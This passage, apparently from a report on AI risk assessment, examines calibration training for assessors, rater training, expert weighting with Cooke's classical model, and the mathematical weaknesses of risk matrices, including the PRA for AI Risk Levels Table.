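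In at least two of the four tournaments, trained forecasters did better partly because they revised their forecasts on each question more often. In the third tournament, they made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 in the untrained group. An assessor who scores a system only once, just before its release, cannot benefit from revising.

In the last tournament, trained forecasters also ticked a box to show which principle they had used for a forecast. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar past events were the most accurate. The forecasters chose when to use this principle, so questions with good comparisons may have been easier. Either way, forecasts of unprecedented harms from AI are likely to be less accurate, because such harms have no close comparisons.

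### Better judgement or just less confidence?

One study's result should make organisations careful about buying a commercial calibration course. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after an online course that takes three to four hours. The course includes six practice tests with feedback. It also teaches people to assume their answer is wrong and explain why, and to ask themselves whether they would rather bet on their answer or on a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence.

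The analysts judged whether statements about the populations of cities were true, and gave population ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. Before the course, they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the statements. Afterwards, their ranges were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the statements.

Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. However, the published averages imply that they were still about 14 points or more overconfident about the ranges and at least 12 points underconfident about the statements, and these errors cancelled out in the combined average. People who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, without helping them to recognise when they were right.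 The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change could come from taking the test twice.

A general loss of confidence pushes estimates for rare harms upwards. An assessor who would have written 1 in 10,000 may decide after such a course that this is overconfident and write 1 in 1,000. The risk's rating then rises by one likelihood level, although nobody has learned anything new about the AI system. An organisation that compares this year's assessments with last year's should therefore record whether its assessors took a course in between.

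Other trials had mixed results. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and found that calibration improved when people were shown their own. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) describes 153 business students who forecast American football games over eleven weeks. Less than half an hour of training with the app modestly improved their calibration and accuracy. This is one of the few signs that general practice can help with real forecasts, although the comparison relied on statistically matching similar students. But Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement from either of two kinds of feedback. One gave people a score after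 every answer and told them after each block whether they were over- or underconfident.

Teaching assessors more about the subject doesn't replace feedback. In an experiment with art slides, Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on people's performance improved their calibration. Lessons about art helped people tell the works apart but also made them more overconfident. Similarly, a briefing on how language models work might help AI assessors tell cases apart but make them more overconfident.

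### Rater training on shared cases

Someone with excellent probability calibration can still misread a severity table. Frame-of-reference training addresses this by teaching raters to apply the same standard. The trainer explains each part of the rubric and describes what a case at each level looks like. Trainees then score sample cases, often videos of people at work, and the trainer shows them the scores experts agreed on and explains the differences.

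John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed the method in *Strategies in Rater Training* (1981). At the time, trainers often just warned raters against common errors, such as being too lenient. Bernardin and Buckley argued that such warnings could replace one bad habit with another, much as the specialists in the 500-question test went from overconfident to underconfident.

Two meta-analyses found that frame-of-reference training makes raters more accurate. David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt's *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (1994) found an average improvement of 0.83 standard deviations, which means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters. *Rater Training Revisited* (2012), by Sylvia Roch and colleagues, covered more studies and found an average improvement of about 0.5 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to about 69%.

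"Accuracy" in these studies usually means closeness to the experts' reference scores, so trainees will also learn any mistakes in those scores. If a trainer had taken the misplaced likelihood examples in PRA for AI as the standard, the whole team would have learned those errors. A trainer should check the reference scores against outside facts wherever possible.

Trained raters may also remember less of what they saw. In *Frame-of-Reference Training and Cognitive Categorization* (1992), Lorne Sulsky and David Day found that trained raters gave more accurate ratings but were worse at recognising which specific behaviours had occurred. The raters seem to have remembered a general impression of each person and filled in the details from it. AI assessors can avoid this by entering the evidence in the log as they read, before they choose a level.

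### Strict assessors and inconsistent ones

Simple agreement rates can't show what kind of training an assessor needs. Suppose two assessors, E and F, each score ten practice cases. The table shows how far each score was from the reference level.

| Assessor | Difference from the reference level, case by case | Average difference | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | +1, +1, 0, +1, +2, +1, 0, +1, +1, +2 | +1 | 2 of 10 |
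| F | −2, +1, 0, +2, −1, 0, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 2 of 10 |

Both match the reference on only two cases. E is strict but fairly consistent, so subtracting one level from every score would raise the number of matches to six. F is right on average but inconsistent, so no fixed correction would help. In a real assessment, F is more worrying because nobody can tell which of F's scores are too low.

Research on essay marking suggests that training does more to make each rater consistent than to reduce differences in strictness between raters. In *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects* (1998), Sara Cushing Weigle studied eight new and eight experienced raters of English compositions. Before training, the new raters tended to be stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. After training, they were more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in strictness.

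An organisation should therefore expect assessors to still differ in strictness after training, and measure the differences. It could then subtract a level from E's scores, but only if E is too strict by the same amount throughout the scale. Since the severity levels in PRA for AI differ by factors of 20 to 143, it would be safer to ask E to reconsider than to change the scores automatically.

The effects of calibration exercises can also fade. Tom Lumley and Tim McNamara, in *Rater Characteristics and Rater Bias* (1995), found that examiners' strictness in a spoken English test changed between test sessions, and recommended new training before each one. A single calibration exercise when an assessor joins the team is therefore probably not enough.

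Training for clinical assessors has had mixed results. Eric Holmboe and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Training in Direct Observation of Medical Residents' Clinical Competence*, randomly assigned medical teachers to a four-day course or no course. Eight months later, those who took it rated videos of junior doctors more strictly. David Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of Rater Training on Reliability and Accuracy of Mini-CEX Scores*, tested a half-day workshop that included frame-of-reference training, but it improved neither agreement nor accuracy. The longer course may have worked because it gave teachers more practice, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

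The eight people who rated threats to Google's payment system for AI agents had two practice cases beforehand and later agreed closely with the original rater. The practice may have helped, but all eight had it, so we can't tell how well they would have agreed without it.

### Using test questions to weight experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, presented his "classical model" in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It measures experts' performance on test questions and gives the better performers more weight in the final estimate, rather than trying to improve the experts.

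The organisers add ten or more questions from the experts' field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high figure.

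The calibration score C measures how well the answers fit this pattern:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in zone i, pᵢ is the share expected there, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the pattern at least this badly by chance. The expert's weight is C multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose C falls below a cutoff get no weight.

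The following table uses invented results on 20 questions and a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | True values in each zone, from bottom to top | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 67% |
| H | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 33% |
| I | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3.0 | 0% |

The model gives no weight to Expert I, whose 90% ranges missed half of the true values. Expert I gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most knowledgeable in a meeting, but information matters mainly for choosing between experts who are already reasonably well calibrated.

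The fairest test of the model is to calculate the weights from some of the questions and see how well they work on the rest. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of them, which could easily be luck. Cooke objected that leaving out single questions puts performance weighting at a disadvantage. Abigail Colson and Cooke later tested many ways of splitting the questions in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 newer studies, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

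In *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (2021), Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi also tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. They randomly reshuffled the experts' answers many times. This almost never produced differences between experts as large as the real ones, so at least some of the difference is lasting.

The remaining dispute is whether the test questions resemble the real ones. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), doubted that the resemblance is close enough to justify weighting experts unequally. The validation studies don't fully answer this, since they use some test questions to predict performance on others, and the real questions often had no known answers to check against.

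Ten questions are also very few for judging an individual. A perfectly calibrated expert will miss three or more of ten 90% ranges about 7% of the time. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain only 70% of the true values will miss two or fewer about 38% of the time. With so few questions, the method can exclude extremely overconfident experts but can't reliably rank the others.

No published study of AI risk appears to have used the classical model to weight its experts. For a panel on cyberattacks, the test questions could cover incident statistics or benchmark results due within weeks. Results from experiments on how much an AI model helps novice attackers would be even better, because SaferAI's two groups of experts disagreed about this. A question about how many companies paid a ransom last year tests a different kind of knowledge.

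The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity suggests that giving more weight to accurate forecasters wouldn't settle the largest disagreements. In 2025 the institute checked participants' forecasts on questions that had been resolved by then and found no clear relationship between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-run risk. Such weighting would therefore have done little to show whether the specialists or the superforecasters were right about extinction.

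### Why practice can't confirm "1 in 10,000"

Suppose an assessor gives each of 40 possible harms a probability of 1 in 10,000, and after a year none has happened. The table shows how likely this result would be at different true probabilities, assuming the harms are independent.

| True probability of each harm | Chance that none of 40 happens | Chance that none of 3,000 happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 74% |
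| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10 | 1.5% | Almost zero |

If an assessor gives each of 40 harms a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the true probability is 1 in 100, there is still a two in three chance that none of them happens and the assessor's record looks perfect. The organisers would need about 3,000 questions to detect a tenfold underestimate with 95% confidence. A Brier score wouldn't help, because if none of the 40 harms happened, this assessor would score 0.00000002 and one who wrote 1 in 1,000 for each would score 0.000002, and both scores would look perfect. Only a harm that did happen would be informative, since there would be only a 0.4% chance of seeing one or more among the 40 if the assessor's figures were right.

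AI harms are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 10% chance that someone will find a general way around AI safeguards, and that 20 attacks would then follow. The assessor therefore gives each attack a 10% chance. Either all 20 happen or none does, so the observed frequency will be 0% or 100%. The assessor will look badly calibrated either way, even if 10% was a sensible estimate.

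*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that assessors who get no feedback between judgements can expect to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they think the events are independent. The paper concludes that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". That seems too pessimistic for ordinary forecasting, given the later results of the Good Judgment Project, but it is a serious objection to judging AI assessors by their record on a group of related catastrophes.

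The groups with the best natural calibration, such as the weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players that Kelly and Mandel mention, learn quickly whether they were right. AI assessors lack this advantage, and someone who estimates the chance of an AI-caused pandemic may never find out whether they were right.

The first of two partial ways around the lack of feedback is to practise on frequencies instead of single events. Nobody can check a 1 in 10,000 estimate for one unprecedented disaster, but public records show what fraction of people die from a given cause each year. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to judge such frequencies in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) and found that they tended to overestimate rare causes of death, such as botulism, and underestimate common ones, such as diabetes. A few dozen questions like these could show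 whether an assessor confuses 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 100,000, but would not test the assessor's understanding of AI.

The second is to train on the separate steps of a scenario. The attack on ten hospitals had a probability of 1 in 5,000, but its three steps had probabilities of 5%, 5% and 8%, a range that practice can test. If an assessor gives 5% to each of 60 practice questions, about three of the events should happen. If about 15 happen, the assessor's estimates are much too low. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the true rate were 10%, three or fewer events would happen in about 14% of such sets of 60 questions. An assessor who halved the probability of all three steps would make the whole attack look eight times less likely than it is.

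### A practice session for AI assessors

A team could combine the useful parts of these exercises in a half-day session. Assessors would score cases alone, compare their scores with known outcomes, discuss cases near a boundary, and then score new cases.

To calibrate severity ratings, the trainer needs incidents with well-documented harm. Serious AI incidents are still scarce, so the set below includes older software failures and a cyberattack. The severity levels come from the death and damage thresholds in PRA for AI.

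| Incident | Known harm | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car hits a pedestrian in Arizona, 2018 | 1 death | HSL-1 |
| Faulty trading software at Knight Capital, 2012 | About $440 million lost | HSL-2 |
| Faulty CrowdStrike software update, 2024 | About $5.4 billion lost by the largest US companies | HSL-2 or HSL-3 |
| Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths; about $20 billion in costs to Boeing | HSL-2 or HSL-3 |
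| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | About $10 billion in damage | HSL-3 |

Each assessor first reads a description of a past incident, with the name and outcome removed, then estimates the harm and chooses a level. For NotPetya, the description might be that attackers have hidden destructive code in updates to a widely used Ukrainian accounting program. Assessors who recognise a case should say so, because their score then shows only that they can look up a known harm in the table. Language models will have been trained on accounts of every famous incident, so testing one as an assessor requires cases from after its training data ends.

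The trainer then reveals the outcomes and asks whether each error came from the estimate or from applying the rubric. An assessor who expected NotPetya to cost $100 million misjudged the attack, while one who expected $10 billion and still chose HSL-2 misread the rubric. More practice with the rubric would correct only the second error.

Cases near a boundary between severity levels deserve most of the discussion. The figure for CrowdStrike covers only the largest US companies, and the worldwide loss may well have exceeded $7 billion, the threshold for HSL-3. The 737 MAX crashes are HSL-2 by deaths and HSL-3 by Boeing's costs, so the team has to decide whether a manufacturer's losses count as harm. Other traders gained part of what Knight Capital lost, so the team also has to decide whether to count the full loss. The team should write down a rule for each question and apply it in the real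 assessment. The trainer should vary the cases so that people don't start looking only for software failures.

Assessors can't learn to judge likelihood from these incidents, because all of them happened. Someone who practised only on them would learn to expect harm too often. The trainer needs a separate set of about 40 yes-or-no questions about possible events in recent months, many of which didn't happen. One might ask whether a particular company would report a major data breach by a certain date. Practice on past events is sometimes called hindcasting, and Wisakanto and colleagues suggest it as a way to check risk estimates. After the first 20 questions, each assessor sees how often events happened when they had put the likelihood at about 10%, 30% or 50%.

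Finally, everyone scores new incidents and answers the other 20 questions, because repeating the old ones would test only memory. Half the team can start with one set and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for improvement. The trainer should report each assessor's average difference from the reference levels separately from their inconsistency, as in the example of E and F.

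The evidence for these parts varies a lot.

| Part of the session | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Scoring sample cases and comparing with reference scores | Two meta-analyses from performance appraisal, but a half-day workshop for doctors failed |
| Lesson on base rates, updating and biases (under an hour) | Four randomised tournaments on political and economic questions |
| Feedback on probability estimates | Several positive experiments and at least one recent failure; weak transfer to other tasks |
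| Discussing boundary cases and writing rules | Indirect: discussion exposed unclear wording in studies of expert elicitation |
| Second scoring on new cases | A way to measure improvement, with little evidence that it causes any |
| The whole session, with AI assessors | None |

A large organisation could test the calibration session by having all its assessors score the same AI system, with a randomly chosen half taking the session before scoring and the other half taking it afterwards. It would need about 64 assessors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. Few AI developers have that many people doing this work, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

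## What is lost when levels are combined into one risk score?

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell holds a colour or a number that sets the priority of every risk in it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says each axis must cover every outcome that people think possible, usually in three to eight bands. Managers like the format because they can quickly see what to deal with first. But many pairs of levels share a score, so a reader who has only the score can't tell which pair it came from.

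PRA for AI has a matrix of this kind, the Risk Levels Table, which converts each combination of severity level (HSL) and likelihood level (LL) into a Risk Level (RL) from 0 to 9. The attack on ten hospitals, at HSL-2 and LL-5, gets an RL of 3.

### Why multiplying ranks has no fixed meaning

Many organisations fill in their matrix by numbering the levels on each axis and multiplying. The numbers are ordinal, so they show which level is higher but not by how much, and the product depends on how the levels are numbered. For example, one risk might be "medium" on both of two five-level scales, while another has low likelihood (the second level) and high severity (the fourth). If the levels on both scales are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the first risk scores 9 and the second 8. If they are numbered 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, the first still scores 9 but the second scores 10, so the ranking reverses even though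 the assessments haven't changed.

| Numbers for the five levels | Medium × medium | Low × high | Which risk ranks as worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 8 | Medium × medium |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (lower is worse) | 9 | 8 | Low × high |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 | 16 | Neither |

The two risks are the same in every row. Both directions of numbering are used in practice. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises work by Philip Thomas and colleagues, who examined 30 oil-industry papers that recommended risk matrices. Five of the papers gave the worst risks the lowest numbers, and the rest gave them the highest. Small changes to the boundaries between categories could also reorder the risks.

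At least one AI company multiplies. Its safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, scores each hazard from 1 to 64 using the formula

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Stelling and colleagues couldn't work out how the company arrives at the number for each part of the formula. The formula also lowers the score of a hazard that is easy to detect. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to the same feature in an older engineering method, because detecting a hazard doesn't make it less harmful. Early detection may let people limit the damage, but then assessors should lower the severity rating, where a reader can see the change.

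Some assessors who multiply ranks know the problem and interpret the results with care. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking proton-therapy treatments by how much each reduced a score calculated by multiplying ranks. Checks based on machine log files cut the total score by 40.3%, and physical measurements cut it by 34.7%. The report lists the arithmetic of ordinal scales among its method's limitations and warns against treating the percentages as changes in the probability of harm.

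Adding levels is easier to justify than multiplying them, provided that both scales rise by a constant factor. If each step on either scale were a tenfold increase, a rise of one level in severity would offset a fall of one level in likelihood, and the sum of the two levels would give the rough size of the expected harm. Likelihood in PRA for AI rises in tenfold steps, at least from LL-1 to LL-8, but the severity thresholds rise by factors of 20 to 143.

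### Cox's case against risk matrices

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many of the other pairs fall in the same category. JPT describes an oil-industry matrix whose top category begins at $20 million, so a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss are rated the same.

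A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one of an ounce five times an hour and the other of ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would probably get the top frequency rating, and the ten-pound leak would be given priority because its severity rating would be higher. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, compared with ten pounds for the other.

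The most damaging result concerns hazards whose severity rises as their frequency falls. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it using a matrix with two levels on each axis. A hazard is high risk if its severity and frequency are both high, low risk if both are low, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose the boundary on each axis is 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity.

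| Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Both "low" risks are larger than both "medium" ones. The same holds for every hazard on this line, so someone who used the matrix to decide whether a low or a medium risk was larger would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

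Among real hazards, the more severe ones are often less frequent, partly because people work hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore tested whether a risk matrix would misrank twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. The matrix put none of the real infections in the wrong order, although its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. The researchers found reversals only after adding four hypothetical infections. They conclude that organisations should let matrices "inform, but not drive" decisions rather than abandon them wholesale. That seems fair, although the sample was small and the severity figures were judgements rounded to powers of ten.

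Cox also worked out what a matrix needs in order to get at least the extremes right. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* sets out three conditions for a matrix whose top category is red and whose bottom category is green:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Between-ness:** a risk that grows steadily in both likelihood and severity never jumps straight from green to red.
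- **Consistent colouring:** cells with equally large risks get the same colour, at least at the red and green ends.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

The bottom row has to be green because its likelihoods go down to zero. A severe harm with a likelihood of 0.001 is a smaller risk than a hazard that scores 0.3 on both scales and belongs in the green corner. Every catastrophe in the bottom row is therefore green, including one at the top of the row's likelihood range that deserves urgent attention. PRA for AI can avoid this because LL-1 begins at 1 in 100 million instead of zero, which keeps the expected harm of the worst scenarios above a known minimum.

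### Testing the Risk Levels Table

Here is the table that Wisakanto and colleagues use, without the LL-0 row, in which every entry is 0.

| | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
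| LL-2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The table comes without a formula, but in 33 of its 48 cells the Risk Level is the sum of the two levels minus 4, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 9 as 9. Thirteen of the other 15 cells have a higher number than this formula gives, and somebody seems to have raised them on purpose, because all thirteen combine a severe harm with a low likelihood.

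Expected deaths, the probability of a harm multiplied by the number of people it would kill, are a reasonable test of the table. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves propose that policymakers use the framework to calculate expected losses. These are the smallest and largest expected tolls at each of the upper Risk Levels, with deaths capped at a world population of 8.3 billion:

| Risk Level | Lowest expected deaths | Highest expected deaths |
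|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 350 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 7 | 70 | 5 million |
| 8 | 4,000 | 83 million |
| 9 | 350,000 | 8.3 billion |

RL 6 ranges from a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths (LL-1, HSL-6) to an almost 1 in 1,000 chance of almost 500 million deaths (the top of LL-5, HSL-5). The second risk has about 100,000 times the expected deaths of the first but gets the same score, which is a very large instance of Cox's range compression.

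The ranges also overlap, so the table can rank a risk with fewer expected deaths above one with more. A 10% chance of 700 deaths, or 70 expected deaths, gets RL 7. A 1 in 2,000 chance of 400 million deaths, or 200,000 expected deaths, gets only RL 6. A developer who started with the highest score would deal with the 10% risk first.

Every scenario that the table places at Risk Level (RL) 9 has at least 350,000 expected deaths, and every scenario at RL 0 has fewer than 0.01, so the table easily passes Cox's test of weak consistency. But a higher score guarantees more expected deaths only when two scenarios differ by four or more Risk Levels. With a gap of three, as between RL 4 and RL 7, the lower-scored scenario can still have more expected deaths.

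The score is least stable between LL-1 and LL-0, where rounding an HSL-6 scenario's likelihood up gives RL 6 and rounding it down gives RL 0.

### Does the table give catastrophe extra weight?

A defender could reply that expected deaths are the wrong test. Losing half of humanity may be worse than the same number of deaths spread over many smaller disasters, because civilisation might never recover. A table can reasonably reflect that view by giving severity more weight. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) compares several formulas for combining likelihood and severity, including a quadratic one that does this, and notes that each sets different priorities.

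If the Risk Levels Table worked this way, more severe harms would need fewer expected deaths to reach a given score. The figures below are the lowest numbers of expected deaths at which a harm of each severity can reach each Risk Level.

| To reach at least | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL 6 | 7 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| RL 7 | 70 | 400 | 3,500 | 500 |
| RL 8 | Never | 4,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
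| RL 9 | Never | Never | 350,000 | 5 million |

The numbers mostly rise from left to right, so the table usually gives severe harms less weight than a ranking by expected deaths would. This is because one step up in severity multiplies the death toll by far more than ten, but in the table a single tenfold step down in likelihood cancels it. The thirteen raised cells correct for this only at low likelihoods, and RL 6 is the only level at which a global catastrophe qualifies with fewer expected deaths than a harm at HSL-3.

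For example, a 20% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 5 million chance of a billion deaths both have an expected toll of 200 deaths. Someone especially worried about catastrophe would rank the second higher, but the table gives the first RL 7 and the second RL 6. The defence would be much stronger if the framework stated its weighting. For instance, a rule that multiplied probability by deaths to the power of 1.2 would score the second scenario about sixteen times as high as the first. A critic could then argue for a different exponent.

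Raising scores at the unlikely end is also justified because assessors can hardly tell 1 in 3 million from 1 in 30 million. It therefore makes sense for the table to give LL-1 and LL-2 the same score in most cases.

### Keeping the highest estimate

A team using PRA for AI keeps the highest estimate that remains after discussion. The report card then shows the highest Risk Level among the scenarios for each group of system features, and the highest level overall. Wisakanto and colleagues adopted these rules to avoid underestimating risk and to stop minor scenarios from diluting serious ones.

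The rule's upward bias can exceed a whole level. If assessors are right on average, but each makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one level, the highest estimate before discussion will be too high on average by these amounts:

| Number of independent estimates | Average excess of the highest, in levels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
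| 50 | 2.25 |

On the likelihood scale, an excess of 1.16 levels overstates the probability about fifteenfold. The last row could describe five assessors who each score ten equally risky scenarios, if the report card shows only the highest result. Assessors who read the same documents tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the excess for five assessors would fall to about 0.82 levels, though any error they all shared would remain.

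Teams also need to apply the rule to each assessor's severity and likelihood levels as a pair. Suppose one assessor expects a severe but unlikely harm (HSL-4 at LL-4, Risk Level 4) and another expects a milder, likelier one (HSL-2 at LL-7, Risk Level 5). If the team took the highest severity and the highest likelihood separately, it would record HSL-4 at LL-7, which is Risk Level 7, although neither assessor believes the risk is that high.

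Avoiding underestimation is still a good aim when a missed catastrophe would do far more harm than a false alarm. With five independent assessors, the highest estimate is too low only about 3% of the time. But a team could instead add one level to the median, which would also be too low about 3% of the time. The safety margin would then be visible and wouldn't grow whenever somebody joined the team.

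Taking the highest rating across scenarios is easier to defend than taking the highest across assessors. Averaging across scenarios would be worse, because a developer could lower the average by adding trivial scenarios. However, the maximum does not show how many serious scenarios there are, so a system with one scenario at RL 7 gets the same overall score as a system with thirty. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single number for a whole system "loses critical information", and their workbook also produces a Tallied Risk Matrix, which counts the scenarios at each pair of levels. A reader who sees only the overall maximum on the report card will miss these counts.

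### How well do people read a matrix?

Even a consistent matrix is of little use if readers misjudge the distance between its levels. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested this with members of the British public. Participants saw hypothetical flood risks on five-level scales, where each level meant five times as much as the one below. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood-defence projects had reduced a likelihood more.

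In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices.

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Text | 7.21 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix whose cells grow towards the high-risk corner | 7.75 |

Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Everyone learned that each level was five times the one before, yet the average score was 7.61 with the ordinary numbers and 10.39 with the multiplying ones. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read straight off the multiplying labels, but the advantage remained when the researchers left those questions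 out. The multiplying labels also helped people who saw only text, so the numbers seem to matter more than the picture.

Most participants had never used a risk matrix, and each looked at only one or two risks at a time. Professionals may do better, but they also make mistakes. In a survey of ecologists that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did when both scales were logarithmic.

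These findings are another reason to print figures such as "1 in 1,000" or "40,000 deaths" beside the levels on PRA for AI's two scales. Such labels wouldn't work for the Risk Level, because no single multiple separates RL 6 from RL 7, although RL 7 looks slightly worse.

### Alternatives to a single score

Krisper would drop matrices altogether in favour of probability distributions and simulations, much like those in SaferAI's models of cyberattacks. The result is a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. For the two scenarios with 200 expected deaths, the curves would contain these points:

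| | 20% chance of 1,000 deaths | 1 in 5 million chance of a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 100 deaths | 20% | 1 in 5 million |
| Chance of at least 1 million deaths | 0 | 1 in 5 million |

The curves preserve the difference that is lost in both the Risk Level and the expected toll. But the inputs for unprecedented AI harms would still come mostly from judgement, and Krisper acknowledges that quantitative methods, like matrices, can leave out an important factor. The curves are most useful where there are data for some of the steps.

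A different proposal is to record how much of an estimate reflects ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the probability of rolling a star might be 1/3. But only one side definitely has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides.

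For AI risks, Lohn suggests asking experts not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers form a triplet that adds up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Two experts could both give catastrophe a 25% chance, one with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], who claims to know a great deal, and the other with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], who has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker might act on the first answer but fund research in response to the second.

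In the hospital attack, a triplet would show how little evidence supported the 5% for the first step. It would be much less useful for setting priorities, because almost any unprecedented disaster has a Plausibility near 1. Dempster's rule, the standard method of combining such evidence, can also give badly wrong results when experts disagree. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. The rule discards the combinations in which the diagnoses contradict each other and assigns 100% to the tumour.

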